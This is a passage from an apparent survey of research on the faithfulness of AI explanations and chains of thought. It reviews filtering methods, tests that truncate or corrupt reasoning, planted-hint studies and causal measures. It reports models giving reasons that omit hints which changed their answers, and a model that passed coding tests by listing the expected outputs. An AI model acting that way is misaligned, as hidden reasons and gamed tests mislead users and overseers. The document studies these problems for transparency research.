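The filter's effect on the faithful share depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, the rates at which it passes faithful explanations and the rest. A stricter filter that passed 3 per cent of the faithful explanations and 8 per cent of the rest would also leave a faithful share of 20 per cent. If the two rates are equal, filtering does not change the faithful share, even if the explanations that remain are better written.

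People will tend to reject a faithful explanation when the model's real reason for its answer is a bad one, as with the document classifier that relied on the word "Posting".

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested roughly this kind of filter using a *reward model*, a network that scores responses according to learned human preferences. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 responses to each prompt, each with a chain of thought and an answer, and the reward model selected the highest-scoring one.

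In one experiment, Llama solved algebra problems with a "math book" in its prompt. The book included the solution to the problem, but the prompt told Llama not to use the book's solutions. In the other, Llama filled a gap in a sentence that mentioned a profession, such as toolmaker, with a male or female pronoun. The prompt told it not to rely on stereotypes about professions. Ferreira and colleagues also ran each prompt without the cue (the solution or the profession), replacing the solution with an unrelated one or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". They used the difference in results to estimate how much the cue influenced the answers.

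| Measure | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra: correct answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Algebra: effect of the solution on accuracy | 18.8 points | 15.0 points |
| Algebra: responses that acknowledge the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Pronouns: stereotyped answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: effect of the profession on stereotyped answers | 7.6 points | 20.9 points |
| Pronouns: responses that acknowledge the profession | 23.3% | 30.3% |

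The pronoun experiment gives better evidence that selection can make explanations less faithful. The profession's influence rose by 13.3 points but acknowledgments of it rose by only 7.0, so the selected explanations probably left out the real cause more often. In the algebra experiment, the solution influenced answers slightly less after selection. Hardly any selected responses acknowledged it, but the same was true of single responses. All these figures are averages over a whole test set, so they do not show which explanations were unfaithful.

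The reward model's scores suggest how the harm arises. Among correct algebra responses, it gave lower scores to those that acknowledged using the forbidden solution. It could read only the text, so it could not penalise a response that used the solution without mentioning it. Ferreira and colleagues therefore ran each problem again without the cue and told the reward model whether the answer had changed. This made Llama less likely to produce misleading explanations in both experiments, but developers can do this only for cues they already suspect.

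### What a perfect filter could achieve

A filter cannot pass on a faithful explanation that the generator never wrote. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how often several attempts include a chain of thought that mentions a decisive hint. They added a hint pointing to a particular answer, generated 128 chains per question, and kept those in which the model switched to that answer. From these they estimated the probability that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint. If *c* of the *n* chains for a question mention it, the probability is

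1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*.

When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, the probability that at least one of 16 chains was faithful was close to 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, but stayed below 50 per cent for two Llama models. Generating more chains hardly helped when the hint was hidden-looking data in the prompt or black squares marking an answer. A perfect filter would therefore have had some faithful chains to select with the professor hint, but almost none with the other two.

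A figure of 90 per cent is possible even when most chains don't mention the hint. If each chain had a one-in-eight chance of mentioning it on every question, at least one of 16 chains would do so 88 per cent of the time, because 1 − (7/8)¹⁶ is about 0.88. A filter would still have to find that chain, which it could hardly do without information that the hint mattered. Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a chain without the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short text has to leave out some influences.

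### Relevance

Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020), in *LIREx*, filter explanations before the interpreter classifies a sentence pair. In one of their examples, the premise is that a man stands on his motorbike and the hypothesis is that a man is sitting in a car. Someone who focuses on "sitting" might explain the contradiction by writing "A man cannot be both standing and sitting." Someone who focuses on "car" might write "A motorbike is not a car." LIREx imitates this process in four steps:

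1. For each of the three labels, a network highlights the words in the hypothesis that seem relevant to that label.
2. GPT-2 reads the premise and the highlighted hypothesis, but not the label, and writes an explanation. This gives three explanations per pair.
3. A selector passes on one of them.
4. The interpreter reads the pair with the selected explanation and chooses a label.

The selector is an ordinary classifier that predicts a label from the premise and hypothesis, without seeing the explanations. It then picks the explanation whose highlights were made for that label, which Zhao and Vydiswaran assume is the most likely to be plausible. The selector has therefore predicted the label before the interpreter starts, much like the selector in Jacovi and Goldberg's film review example. The interpreter also learns to reproduce the selector's label probabilities instead of the human labels.

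LIREx scored 91.87 per cent on SNLI, 0.32 points above the same type of classifier without explanations. That is about 30 more correct answers on a test set of roughly 10,000 pairs. On MNLI, which is more varied, it scored 0.27 points below the classifier on one half of the test set and 0.06 points above it on the other.

The interpreter scored 91.07 per cent on SNLI without the explanation, 0.8 points lower than with both inputs, and 62.21 per cent with the explanation alone. Zhao and Vydiswaran conclude that the explanations are faithful because removing either input lowers accuracy, but the 0.8-point drop suggests that the interpreter usually did not use the explanation.

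An interpreter trained on the selected explanations alone scored 90.03 per cent, about 1.5 points below the classifier. But the selector had used the question to choose the explanation, so the choice itself may have conveyed the label. The result therefore may not show that the structural guarantee can be obtained with such a small drop in score.

In another experiment, replacing the selected explanation with one chosen at random from the three lowered accuracy only from 91.80 to 91.55 per cent. When the researchers used NILE's explanations in the same system, a random choice lowered accuracy from 91.46 to 85.58 per cent. They attribute the larger drop to NILE's false explanations. Label leakage could also contribute, since a randomly chosen NILE explanation often has the form of an explanation for a wrong label.

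LIREx's three explanations tend to support the same label because GPT-2 is not given the label each one should support. In one example, the premise described families queuing at an amusement park and the hypothesis was that people were waiting to see a movie. Even the explanation generated for "entailment" was that they were not waiting for a movie. When the explanations agree like this, the filter has little to choose between. LIREx's improvement over NILE seems to come mainly from generating fewer bad explanations.

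### Validity of the reasoning

A filter can also reject a chain of thought that seems likely to lead to a wrong answer. *Mitigating Misleading Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Selective Filtering* (Wu, Zhang and Zhao, 2024) presents SelF-Reasoner, a system built from small versions of T5. One model writes a chain, and a filter reads it with the question. A second model then answers from the question and the chain if the chain passes, or from the question alone if it doesn't.

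Wu and colleagues trained the filter on chains labelled valid if they led to the correct answer and invalid otherwise. They checked these labels by hand on 50 chains of each kind from their largest model. They judged 96 per cent of the chains with correct answers, and 2 per cent of those with wrong answers, to be correct.

| Task | Direct answer | Always using the chain | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
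| ScienceQA (school science) | 86.53% | 84.98% | 87.24% |
| ECQA (common sense) | 58.07% | 54.95% | 58.48% |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of words) | 64.22% | 76.80% | 80.06% |

For LastLetter, the filter was a rule that every given word must appear in the chain. The model sometimes replaced a word with a similar one, such as "speakers" with "speaking", and then used the wrong letter. The rule checks a necessary step of the reasoning, so its decisions are easier to understand than the trained filter's. Wu and colleagues say nobody understands how the trained filter distinguishes valid chains from invalid ones.

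When a reasoning chain is rejected, the user gets an answer produced without one, which happens for about 30 per cent of questions on ScienceQA. A developer could show no explanation for these answers, or have a model write one afterwards (predict-then-explain). Showing the rejected chain would be worse, because it was not part of the model's input when it answered.

With the largest models, chains led to the correct answer on 84.98 per cent of ScienceQA questions. The filter wrongly rejected about 20 per cent of these chains and correctly rejected 78 per cent of the others. Out of 100 chains, it therefore rejects about 17 that led to correct answers and 12 that led to wrong ones, so more than half of the users who lose their explanation would have had a correct answer with it. Of the roughly 71 chains that pass, about 95 per cent had led to correct answers, so passing the filter is a useful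 sign that an answer is right.

An explanation can pass the filter without being faithful, because the answering model always sees the question and may ignore the chain. The filter may also remove some of the most faithful explanations. Asked what results from applying for a job, one model wrote that people generally get praise when they are accepted for a job, and then answered "praise". The chain is wrong, but it probably shows why the answer was wrong. Without the chain, the model correctly answered "being employed", but the user loses the information about how it makes mistakes.

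### Contradicting the explanation

Wiegreffe, Zhao, Wu and their colleagues did not measure how filtering changed faithfulness. Some newer methods test explanations for faithfulness to decide which to keep or rewrite. *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if contradicting it shifts the model's prediction.

An earlier version, *FaithLM* (2024), illustrates the test with the question of whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers "No", and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. Another language model writes the opposite statement, that similar poles pull each other closer, and the software adds it to the question. The model now answers "Yes", so the explanation gets a high score. The score is

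S = f(X) − f(X | ¬E)

Here f(X) is the model's output for its original answer to question *X*, and f(X | ¬E) is its output for the same answer after explanation *E* is contradicted. For instance, if the probability of "No" falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the score is 0.7.

FaithLM uses the score to improve explanations. An explainer model reads its earlier attempts with their scores and tries to write one that scores higher. The loop stops when the contradiction reverses the answer, or after 20 rounds. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 explained the answers that two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, gave to questions on common sense, reading comprehension and causes. The resulting explanations scored well above those written in a single attempt.

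The loop and the evaluation use the same score, so some improvement was almost certain. In a separate check, the explanations became more similar to human ones, but similarity is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. The contradictions were not always reliable either. In a sample of 100 explanations from two datasets, trained classifiers recognised at most 86 per cent of the contradictions as opposite in meaning on one dataset and 82 per cent on the other.

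Chuang and colleagues report a theoretical result that the score is a sound estimator of faithfulness. But their definition of faithfulness does not distinguish a reason the model used from one that would change its answer if stated in the prompt. Vicuna might have answered "No" because it had memorised the sentence "like poles repel", or because questions of this form usually have negative answers. In both cases, a prompt stating that similar poles attract could change its answer to "Yes".

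The score also rewards explanations that only restate the answer. Suppose the explanation is "The positive poles of two magnets do not pull each other closer." Its opposite gives the model the answer "Yes" directly, so it would probably produce a large shift. A loop that searches for high scores could end up favoring such explanations, which is another form of the leakage problem.

### Correcting explanations with important words

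*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) presents SR-NLE, a method in which a model revises its explanation after it has answered. In one version, the model first criticises its explanation in ordinary sentences. In the others, it receives a list of the five input words that mattered most for its answer, obtained from attribution scores or by asking the model itself. The model then rewrites the explanation, up to three times.

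Wang and Atanasova tested faithfulness by inserting a random adjective or adverb into the question, such as changing "Children smiling" to "Children barely smiling" (an invented example). If the new word changes the model's answer, the explanation of the new answer should mention that word. The unfaithfulness rate is the share of these explanations that don't mention it. They ran the test on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets.

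| Method | Average unfaithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| Initial explanation | 54.81% |
| Most typical of 20 explanations | 49.74% |
| Rewriting after a written critique | 47.58% |
| Rewriting with important words named by the model | 37.23% |
| Rewriting with important words from attention scores | 36.02% |

The second row shows results for a filter that selects an explanation without editing it. The model wrote 20 explanations, and software kept the one closest to their average meaning. The unfaithfulness rate fell for all four models on all three datasets, by about five points on average. Sampling may account for some of the difference, because the initial explanation used the most likely words and the 20 candidates were sampled randomly. Still, the result shows that a filter need not lower faithfulness when it selects typical explanations instead of those people like best.

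Telling the model to use important words helped much more, but partly because of how the test works. An inserted word that changes the answer will often be among the five most important, so the model is told to use it. The test checks only whether that word appears in the explanation, so the model could pass by writing that the children are "barely smiling" without saying that "barely" affected the answer. Longer explanations also do better on this test because they mention more words. Length can't explain all of the improvement, though, since written critiques produced much longer explanations and a smaller improvement.

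The small difference between the last two rows suggests that models can often name the words that affect their decisions. But an odd adjective in an ordinary sentence may be easy to pick out even without any information about how the model decides.

### Testing the claims one by one

An explanation may contain both true and false claims about a model, so rejecting the whole explanation discards the true ones too. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces FAX, which filters individual claims. In FAX, a language model collects evidence about another model, including SHAP values, and drafts an explanation. It then splits the draft into claims and tests the uncertain ones on the model it is explaining.

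They used Crafter, a computer game in which a player gathers resources and makes tools. They trained three networks to play it with different aims: finding diamonds, hoarding items, and avoiding attacks on monsters. Suppose a draft claims that the player made a stone pickaxe because it was prioritising iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game state and run the network again:

- If the player still makes the pickaxe, the test has refuted the claim, and FAX removes or rewrites it.
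- If the player does something else, as the claim predicts, FAX can keep the claim.
- If the test fails or its result is unclear, FAX leaves the claim out or marks it as uncertain.

FAX runs the network, unlike a critic that only compares the prose with its SHAP values, so each test result shows how the network behaves. The interpretation can still be wrong. For example, removing the iron might change the player's action for a reason unrelated to its priorities.

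To measure faithfulness, a language model used each finished explanation to predict what the player would do in five altered game states. Software then ran the network in those states and counted the correct predictions. The table shows average results for 41 questions about the players' decisions, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
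| Draft based on tools, without tests | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Draft revised after general reflection | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Draft revised after testing its claims | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The experiment by Kim and colleagues is the clearest before-and-after evidence that checking explanations can make them more faithful. Reflection also rewrote the same drafts, but it barely changed their faithfulness score. When both kinds of revision were scored together on identical drafts, the revisions based on testing claims scored 0.22 higher on average than those based on reflection, and did better on 34 of the 41 questions. An explanation's fluency and informativeness were almost no help in predicting whether it had passed the tests.

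The size of the improvement is less certain. The evaluation alters the game state, as FAX does when it tests claims, so an explanation that reports FAX's test results may make the predictions easy. The evaluation questions also depend on the explanation, so a modest explanation can score better than an ambitious one. Kim and colleagues did not compare FAX with a version in which the language model made as many extra queries without aiming them at particular claims, so the benefit may come partly from having more information about the network.

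Claim tests made almost no difference on three familiar tasks with tabular data: predicting diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. Faithfulness was 0.71 without them and 0.70 with them, and random explanations would score 0.50. A language model with no access to the classifier's behaviour scored 0.74. It could evidently guess what a reasonable classifier would do, so a high score on these tasks is weak evidence that an explanation describes the particular classifier.

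Kim and colleagues then retrained each classifier without its most important feature, such as the number of prior crimes. This made the language model's general knowledge less useful. Explanations scored 0.71 with claim tests and 0.67 without them. Testing claims therefore seems to help most when a model behaves in ways that people or language models wouldn't expect, which is also when a plausible explanation is most likely to mislead.

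These tests more than doubled the amount of text the language model processed, from 14,900 to 38,700 tokens per question. They also require permission to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which a bank's developers usually have but its customers do not.

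## Experiments that change the explanation or the question

FAX checks claims about a game-playing network by changing the game and running the network again. Some similar tests of language models keep the question and change the explanation, to see whether the answer changes. Others change the question until the answer changes, then check whether the new explanation mentions the edit. These tests matter most for pipelines whose interpreter sees the question, because the structural guarantee does not cover those pipelines.

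### Cutting a chain short or adding a mistake

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known tests that change the explanation, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight multiple-choice tasks and collected 100 chains of thought per question, which averaged only four sentences each.

Researchers tested how much of its working a model needed by cutting each chain of thought after every sentence in turn and asking for an answer each time. In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence with a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30 per cent of a population own at least one TV, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The original model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2 per cent. When the second model changed 24 per cent to 20 per cent, the original model calculated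 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent.

The scores below run from 0 to 1. Each is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where the researchers cut or altered the chain.

| Task | Chain cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
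| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On ARC-Easy, the model nearly always gave the same answer even when its chain of thought was changed. LogiQA was unusual because the chain of thought changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy. A developer therefore can't tell from a gain in accuracy how much the answers depend on the chain of thought.

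Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the chain of thought helps the model in ways its stated reasoning doesn't show. Replacing the chain with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no chain, so the extra processing was not what helped. Having another model reword the chain made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against the model encoding information in the phrasing.

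Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that these tests assume the model needs its chain. If it can answer from the question alone, it may ignore a mistake in the chain. The objection is right about unchanged answers, which show that an interpreter with access to the question could do without the explanation. The original explanation may still have described the reasoning correctly. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can be faithful. A changed answer is better evidence, since it shows the interpreter used at least some of the text.

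The form of the reasoning also affects how much the answer depends on it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applies the same two tests to models that split a question into simpler ones. Corrupting this reasoning changed the answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought did.

### Measuring how information reaches the answer

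Jia and colleagues wanted measures that would work on any task, without a new test for each one. They set three requirements for a chain *e* that leads from a question *x* to an answer *y*:

- *Sufficiency*: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer. In symbols, the entropy H(y | e) is low.
- *Completeness*: given the chain, the question provides almost no further information about the answer, so I(x; y | e) is close to zero.
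- *Necessity*: changing the chain changes the answer.

A chain can meet one requirement and fail another. "One cannot be smiling and frowning at the same time" is sufficient for the answer "contradiction", but it is not necessary if the interpreter would have given that answer from the two sentences alone. A chain is complete only if nothing in the input affects the answer without going through the chain.

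To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give only the chain to a separate model and calculate how uncertain it is about the answer. For the other two requirements, they block part of the interpreter's input and measure how far its probabilities move:

bypass = D(p(y | x, e) ‖ p(y | e))

necessity = D(p(y | x, e) ‖ p(y | x))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose there are two possible answers, and an interpreter given the full input assigns them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. If hiding the question changes these to 0.50 and 0.50, the bypass score is about 0.37. If they change only to 0.85 and 0.15, the score is about 0.01.

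Researchers can also calculate how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token. A large share of the total sensitivity from the question indicates that the model bypassed the chain of thought, while a large share from the chain indicates that the model needed it to reach the answer.

Jia and colleagues checked these measures on two models, Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and kept the cases where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen's chains acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's 54.3 per cent. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the entropy and sensitivity measures, but as less faithful on the divergence measure of necessity.

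This is a weak validation, since a meaningless measure would put two models in the right order half the time. The bypass score also became unreliable when a model was almost certain of its answer. The sensitivity shares add up values over tokens, so a longer chain could get a larger share just by having more tokens.

The training experiments may be the more useful part of the work. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct answer and strengthens whatever produced it, including any bypass. In a variant called *CoT Gradient*, only the chain's tokens contribute directly to the changes in the model's parameters. Another variant blocks the answer's access to the question while calculating those changes. Unlike Markovian training, both variants give the model the question whenever it answers.

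In one experiment, a small Gemma model solved arithmetic problems whose prompts included a professor's guess that was right 75 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model followed wrong guesses more often but seldom mentioned them. All four training variants that Jia and colleagues tried increased the mentions. However, they counted any chain of thought containing the guessed number as a mention, which could include chains that only gave it as the final answer. They therefore also changed the number in either the question or the chain and compared the effects on the answer. After ordinary training, changing it in the question had more effect, but after CoT Gradient, changing it in the chain had at least about as much.

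In another experiment, a model asked to repair faulty programs learned to pass the visible tests by listing the expected outputs. Its chains of thought almost never mentioned this trick with ordinary training but often did with CoT Gradient, though the model continued to cheat.

The third experiment trained a larger model on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only after training. CoT Gradient did not reduce how often the model followed these hints, but it preserved references to them in the chain of thought, while ordinary training made such references rarer. Training can apparently make a bypass more visible without removing it, even for a kind of hint absent from training.

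### Replacing a step inside the model

When someone edits a reasoning step in the text, the model's answer may change in response to the inconsistency this creates. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tried to avoid this by changing the model's internal values and leaving the text unchanged.

They used chains of lookups about things with made-up names. In an invented example, the prompt states that Dax's teacher is Mib, that Mib lives in Tolv, and that Rull lives in Senk. Asked where Dax's teacher lives, the model writes "Mib" as its first step and answers "Tolv". The test then works as follows:

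1. Run the model on a changed prompt in which Dax's teacher is Rull.
2. Record its internal values at the point where it writes "Rull".
3. Return to the original prompt and put those values in place of the ones for "Mib".
4. Let the model continue. If it uses the step, it should now answer "Senk".

This is a strict test because a disturbance that merely confuses the model is unlikely to produce the predicted answer, "Senk". The original prompt also still contains the fact that Dax's teacher is Mib, so a model that bypassed its chain would answer "Tolv".

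Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched to the predicted answer in 76.9 per cent of cases. Replacing values at random positions in the same way caused the switch in 11.3 per cent of cases, and even replacing the fact in the prompt itself caused it in only 83 per cent. An interpreter that sees the whole question can therefore still rely mostly on the written steps for its answer, at least when it is prompted to write down each step and the task is a series of lookups.

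Editing the text instead changed the answer as predicted in 88.2 per cent of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the chain. It did so by 11.4 points when they compared the two methods on the same steps. The gap was 20.2 points with two lookups and 6.6 with six. They recommend treating results from text editing as upper limits.

The true figure could also be higher than theirs. They replaced the values in one layer at a time, so information about the original name could still reach later parts of the text from the layers below. It is probably safer to say that dependence lies somewhere between the two results.

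### Task difficulty

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their chains of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, writing a chain changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than the 13-billion-parameter model's. They suspected that a model ignores its chain when it can already answer confidently. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests this idea with more than 21,000 altered chains from Gemma-2-9B and smaller sets from two other models.

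The procedure resembles the earlier test with added mistakes. The researchers took a correct chain and changed one step, for example by altering a number or inserting the claim that a wrong option was clearly right. They then deleted everything after the changed step and had the model continue from there. The table shows how often the model ended with a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

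| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent, so it followed false steps more often where it found the questions harder. Differences in the kind of change made to each set do not explain this pattern. Altered numbers misled Gemma in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K and 64.5 per cent on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Within MMLU, which had the same format and changes throughout, the rate ranged from 7.5 per cent for high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent for "global facts".

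The 44 per cent figure for BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest set, is based on the software's labels and is probably too high. Two people who checked a random sample attributed 24 per cent of its results to the false step. Their figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15 per cent and zero, so the three sets stayed in the same order.

DeepSeek does not fit the pattern, because it was more accurate on MMLU than on GSM8K but was misled less often. Its training as a reasoning model may have taught it to check its steps. The researchers also kept only its longer chains, which changed the mix of questions.

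When a model answers correctly after a false step, it may have ignored the step or read and corrected it. Only ignoring the step suggests a bypass, but judge models could not reliably tell the two apart. Depending on their instructions, judges classified between 4 and 89 per cent of Gemma's correct continuations as ignoring the step.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did not find that dependence grew with difficulty. Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75 and 79 per cent from two lookups to six, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 68.4 to 29.7 per cent. Made-up names may explain part of the difference, because a model cannot know the answers beforehand and may need its reasoning chain even for two lookups. The smaller model also had to carry the altered step correctly through the remaining lookups, so some of its failures may be ordinary mistakes.

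The same interpreter may depend on its explanations for some questions and ignore them for others. Labelling the smiling and frowning children is presumably one of the easier questions, where the interpreter is most likely to ignore the explanation. A developer who tests only hard questions would miss such cases.

### Cues that the model does not mention

Researchers can also plant a cue in the question and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for chains of thought in 2023. The cue, as Parcalabescu and Frank describe it, might be a user's suggested answer or a set of worked examples whose correct answer is always (A). The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their chains of thought gave other reasons.

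Explanations from models trained to reason at length were somewhat more likely to mention what had changed the answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put a black square beside the correct option in several easy examples, then beside a possibly wrong option in the real question. When the square changed the answer, 3 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations mentioned it, compared with 17, 25 and 35 per cent for the reasoning models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Google.

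A study by Chen and colleagues in the same year produced the most widely quoted figures. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the study used six kinds of hint, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about 25 per cent of the hints that had changed its answer, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including some released in early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer the hint suggested. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

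These rates do not show that models have become more open since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its earlier result. Young thinks the likely reasons are more explicit hints, a different criterion for acknowledgment, and possibly an updated version of the model.

A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, though final answers may also omit the hint simply because they are short. In either case, a product that displays only the final answer would usually leave out a cause that the model had written down in its reasoning.

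Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A user who relies on such explanations could overestimate how much the model worked out without help.

Parcalabescu and Frank object to counting every omission as a failure. They point out that a model may not recognise a cue such as the position of the right answers, so we should not expect the model to report it. Even if this excuses the omission, the user still receives an explanation that leaves out the decisive cause.

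### Deciding what counts as a mention

Young (2026) compared three ways of scoring the chains from the same 10,276 cases in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. A search for set phrases found acknowledgments in 74.4 per cent. Passing the remaining cases to three judge models raised this to 82.6 per cent. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint, the figure was 69.7 per cent.

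| Hint | Set phrases and three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer that the grading software expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The professor's opinion accounts for about a third of the disagreements, more than any other hint. Nearly all of these involve chains that mention the opinion but that the judge classified as not depending on it. The method also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first by one method, with 98.9 per cent, and seventh by the other, with 68.3 per cent.

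The stricter criterion is closer to what a user needs, since an explanation can mention the professor and still falsely attribute the answer to something else. But the judge has to infer from the text whether the hint mattered, and Young did not compare its verdicts with human ones. Zaman and Srivastava compared a different judge's verdicts with their own labels and found 80 per cent agreement. Because acknowledgments were rare, agreement could be this high even though the judge detected them poorly. Only 36 per cent of the chains that it marked as acknowledging the hint did so, and it found only 31 per cent of those that did. Their conclusions held when they repeated their main tests on chains with no words from the hint.

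Rates from studies with different classifiers are therefore not comparable, and one paper may report 39 per cent where another reports 75 per cent for the same behaviour. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, though Young's rankings show that they can also depend on the method.

The same problem affects filters. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ranked models' explanations by two published measures of faithfulness and used the highest-ranked ones as examples in prompts. The two measures often disagreed about which explanations to keep, and choosing by faithfulness improved accuracy only slightly on average.

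### Incomplete or unfaithful?

A planted cue can reach the answer through the bypass or through the chain. Showing that the chain omits the cue does not reveal which path it took. Zaman and Srivastava separated the two by combining questions and chains from different runs. Let *x* be the question without the hint and *x*ₕ the question with it, and let *e* and *e*ₕ be the chains that the model writes for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

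direct effect = p(xₕ, e) − p(x, e)

indirect effect = p(x, eₕ) − p(x, e)

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added but the old chain is kept, and the indirect effect is the change when the new chain is used without the hint. If the probability is 0.10 at first, 0.40 with the hint and the old chain, and 0.50 with the new chain but no hint, the direct effect is 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.40.

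Zaman and Srivastava applied this to chains that did not mention the hint. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. When the hint was an answer in the metadata, the direct effect was usually larger. Black-square hints worked mostly through the chain. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, the chain made the answer in the metadata less likely.

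They think this supports the view that such chains may be merely incomplete, and that tests based on mentions alone therefore overstate the problem. When they replaced such a chain with three dots in another test, the answer changed in up to 60 per cent of cases for the small models and 72 per cent for the larger ones.

These results show that chains can affect the answer even when they omit the hint, but they are less reassuring about what users learn. A chain written under the influence of a hint may end by stating the hinted answer, and any model that reads it will then tend to give that answer. The hint may also have determined the conclusion before the chain was built to support it, much as the selector chose "disappointed" for an undisclosed reason. By the standard of Barez and colleagues, the chain would have causal relevance but not completeness. Calling the explanation incomplete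 hardly makes it better if the user would have objected to the omitted cause.

Young mentions an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model even if it doesn't fully reflect the model's computation. Someone checking an agent for sabotage may need only a sign of the plan, but a missing hint matters more to someone deciding whether to accept a particular answer, because they need to know what the answer was based on.

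When a pipeline's interpreter is given the question, the hint's direct and indirect effects are more informative than how often explanations mention the hint. A large direct effect shows that the hint is influencing the interpreter without going through the explanation, which a developer could try to reduce by hiding part of the question or changing the training. A large indirect effect with no mention of the hint suggests that the generator is writing the hint's influence into the explanation.

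### Inserted words

Planted cues are usually obvious. The word-insertion test that Wang and Atanasova used to evaluate SR-NLE is meant to detect subtler influences. Atanasova and colleagues introduced it in 2023. They trained a helper model to insert words that change the answer, and failed any explanation that did not mention the inserted words. Parcalabescu and Frank note, as Atanasova and colleagues had acknowledged, that an inserted word may shift the model's attention to other words, so an explanation that cites those words instead could be right.

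Atanasova and colleagues also turned the reasons stated in an explanation into a new question and checked whether the model gave the same answer. Up to 14 per cent of explanations failed this test on e-SNLI, and up to 40 per cent failed on a set of commonsense questions. The rules for building the new questions differed between the two datasets, which may partly explain the gap.

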